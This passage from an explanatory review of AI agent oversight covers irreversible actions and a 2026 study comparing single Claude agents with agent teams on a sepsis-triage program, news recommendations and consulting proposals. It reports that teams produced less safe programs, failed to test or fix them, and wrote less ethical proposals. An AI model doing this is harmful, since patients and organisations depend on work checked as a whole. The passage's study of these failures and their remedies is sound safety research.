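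The most dangerous actions are often the hardest to undo, so *Parallax* recommends human approval before irreversible actions that affect outside systems. For example, a company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse outside effects such as payments.

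Reversibility has a practical advantage over difficulty as a guide to placing checks. Before an agent starts, a company can sort the agent's tools by whether their effects can be undone, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes, but the company may not learn how hard a task is until the agent has failed.

### Responsibility for the whole system

Checking each agent's work separately can miss a failure in what a team produces together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two software tasks and ten consulting proposals. The agents in a team shared a goal and all used the same Claude model.

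One software task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. These goals conflict. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treating only 27 of those 28, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The other task was to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, balancing a low share of misinformation against a high number of views.

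Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders. Each model usually had about 30 runs in each arrangement. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's. Depending on the task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
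| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so neither its ability nor its result on one task would have predicted how safely its teams worked on the other. A lower safety score doesn't always mean worse work overall, because a program that treats fewer patients also costs less. But a hospital that had tested only the single agent would get a very different balance of safety and cost from the team than it saw in testing.

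Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only about 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The behaviours therefore account for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap on the news task, and that 16% could be due to chance.

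These percentages don't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, because Srinivasan and colleagues observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. The language model that identified the behaviours also had access to each run's result, which may have influenced its output, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

This table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, for each of several changes tested on the teams.

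| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with a lead tested the finished program and fixed problems more often. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, didn't increase testing. It seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts, which may be why combining it with a lead worked best.

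Group chat helped some models but not others. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A likely reason is that they judged one coder's submission at a time and could only request changes to it. Telling every coder that they were responsible for safety also didn't reliably help, perhaps because each could still expect another to act.

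The consulting proposals ranged from hospital cost management to evading sanctions. Teams of 11 or 12 agents produced less ethical proposals than a single agent when they used Opus 4.1 and, to some extent, Opus 4.7. The gaps were smaller with the other models. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document as well worked best. These results are less certain because another language model scored the proposals and many runs had no score.

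People who supervise teams of agents also need to look at the whole system, although none of Srinivasan and colleagues' safety leads was a person. Someone who reviews each coder's part separately could approve all eight without noticing that the finished program sends patients with sepsis home.
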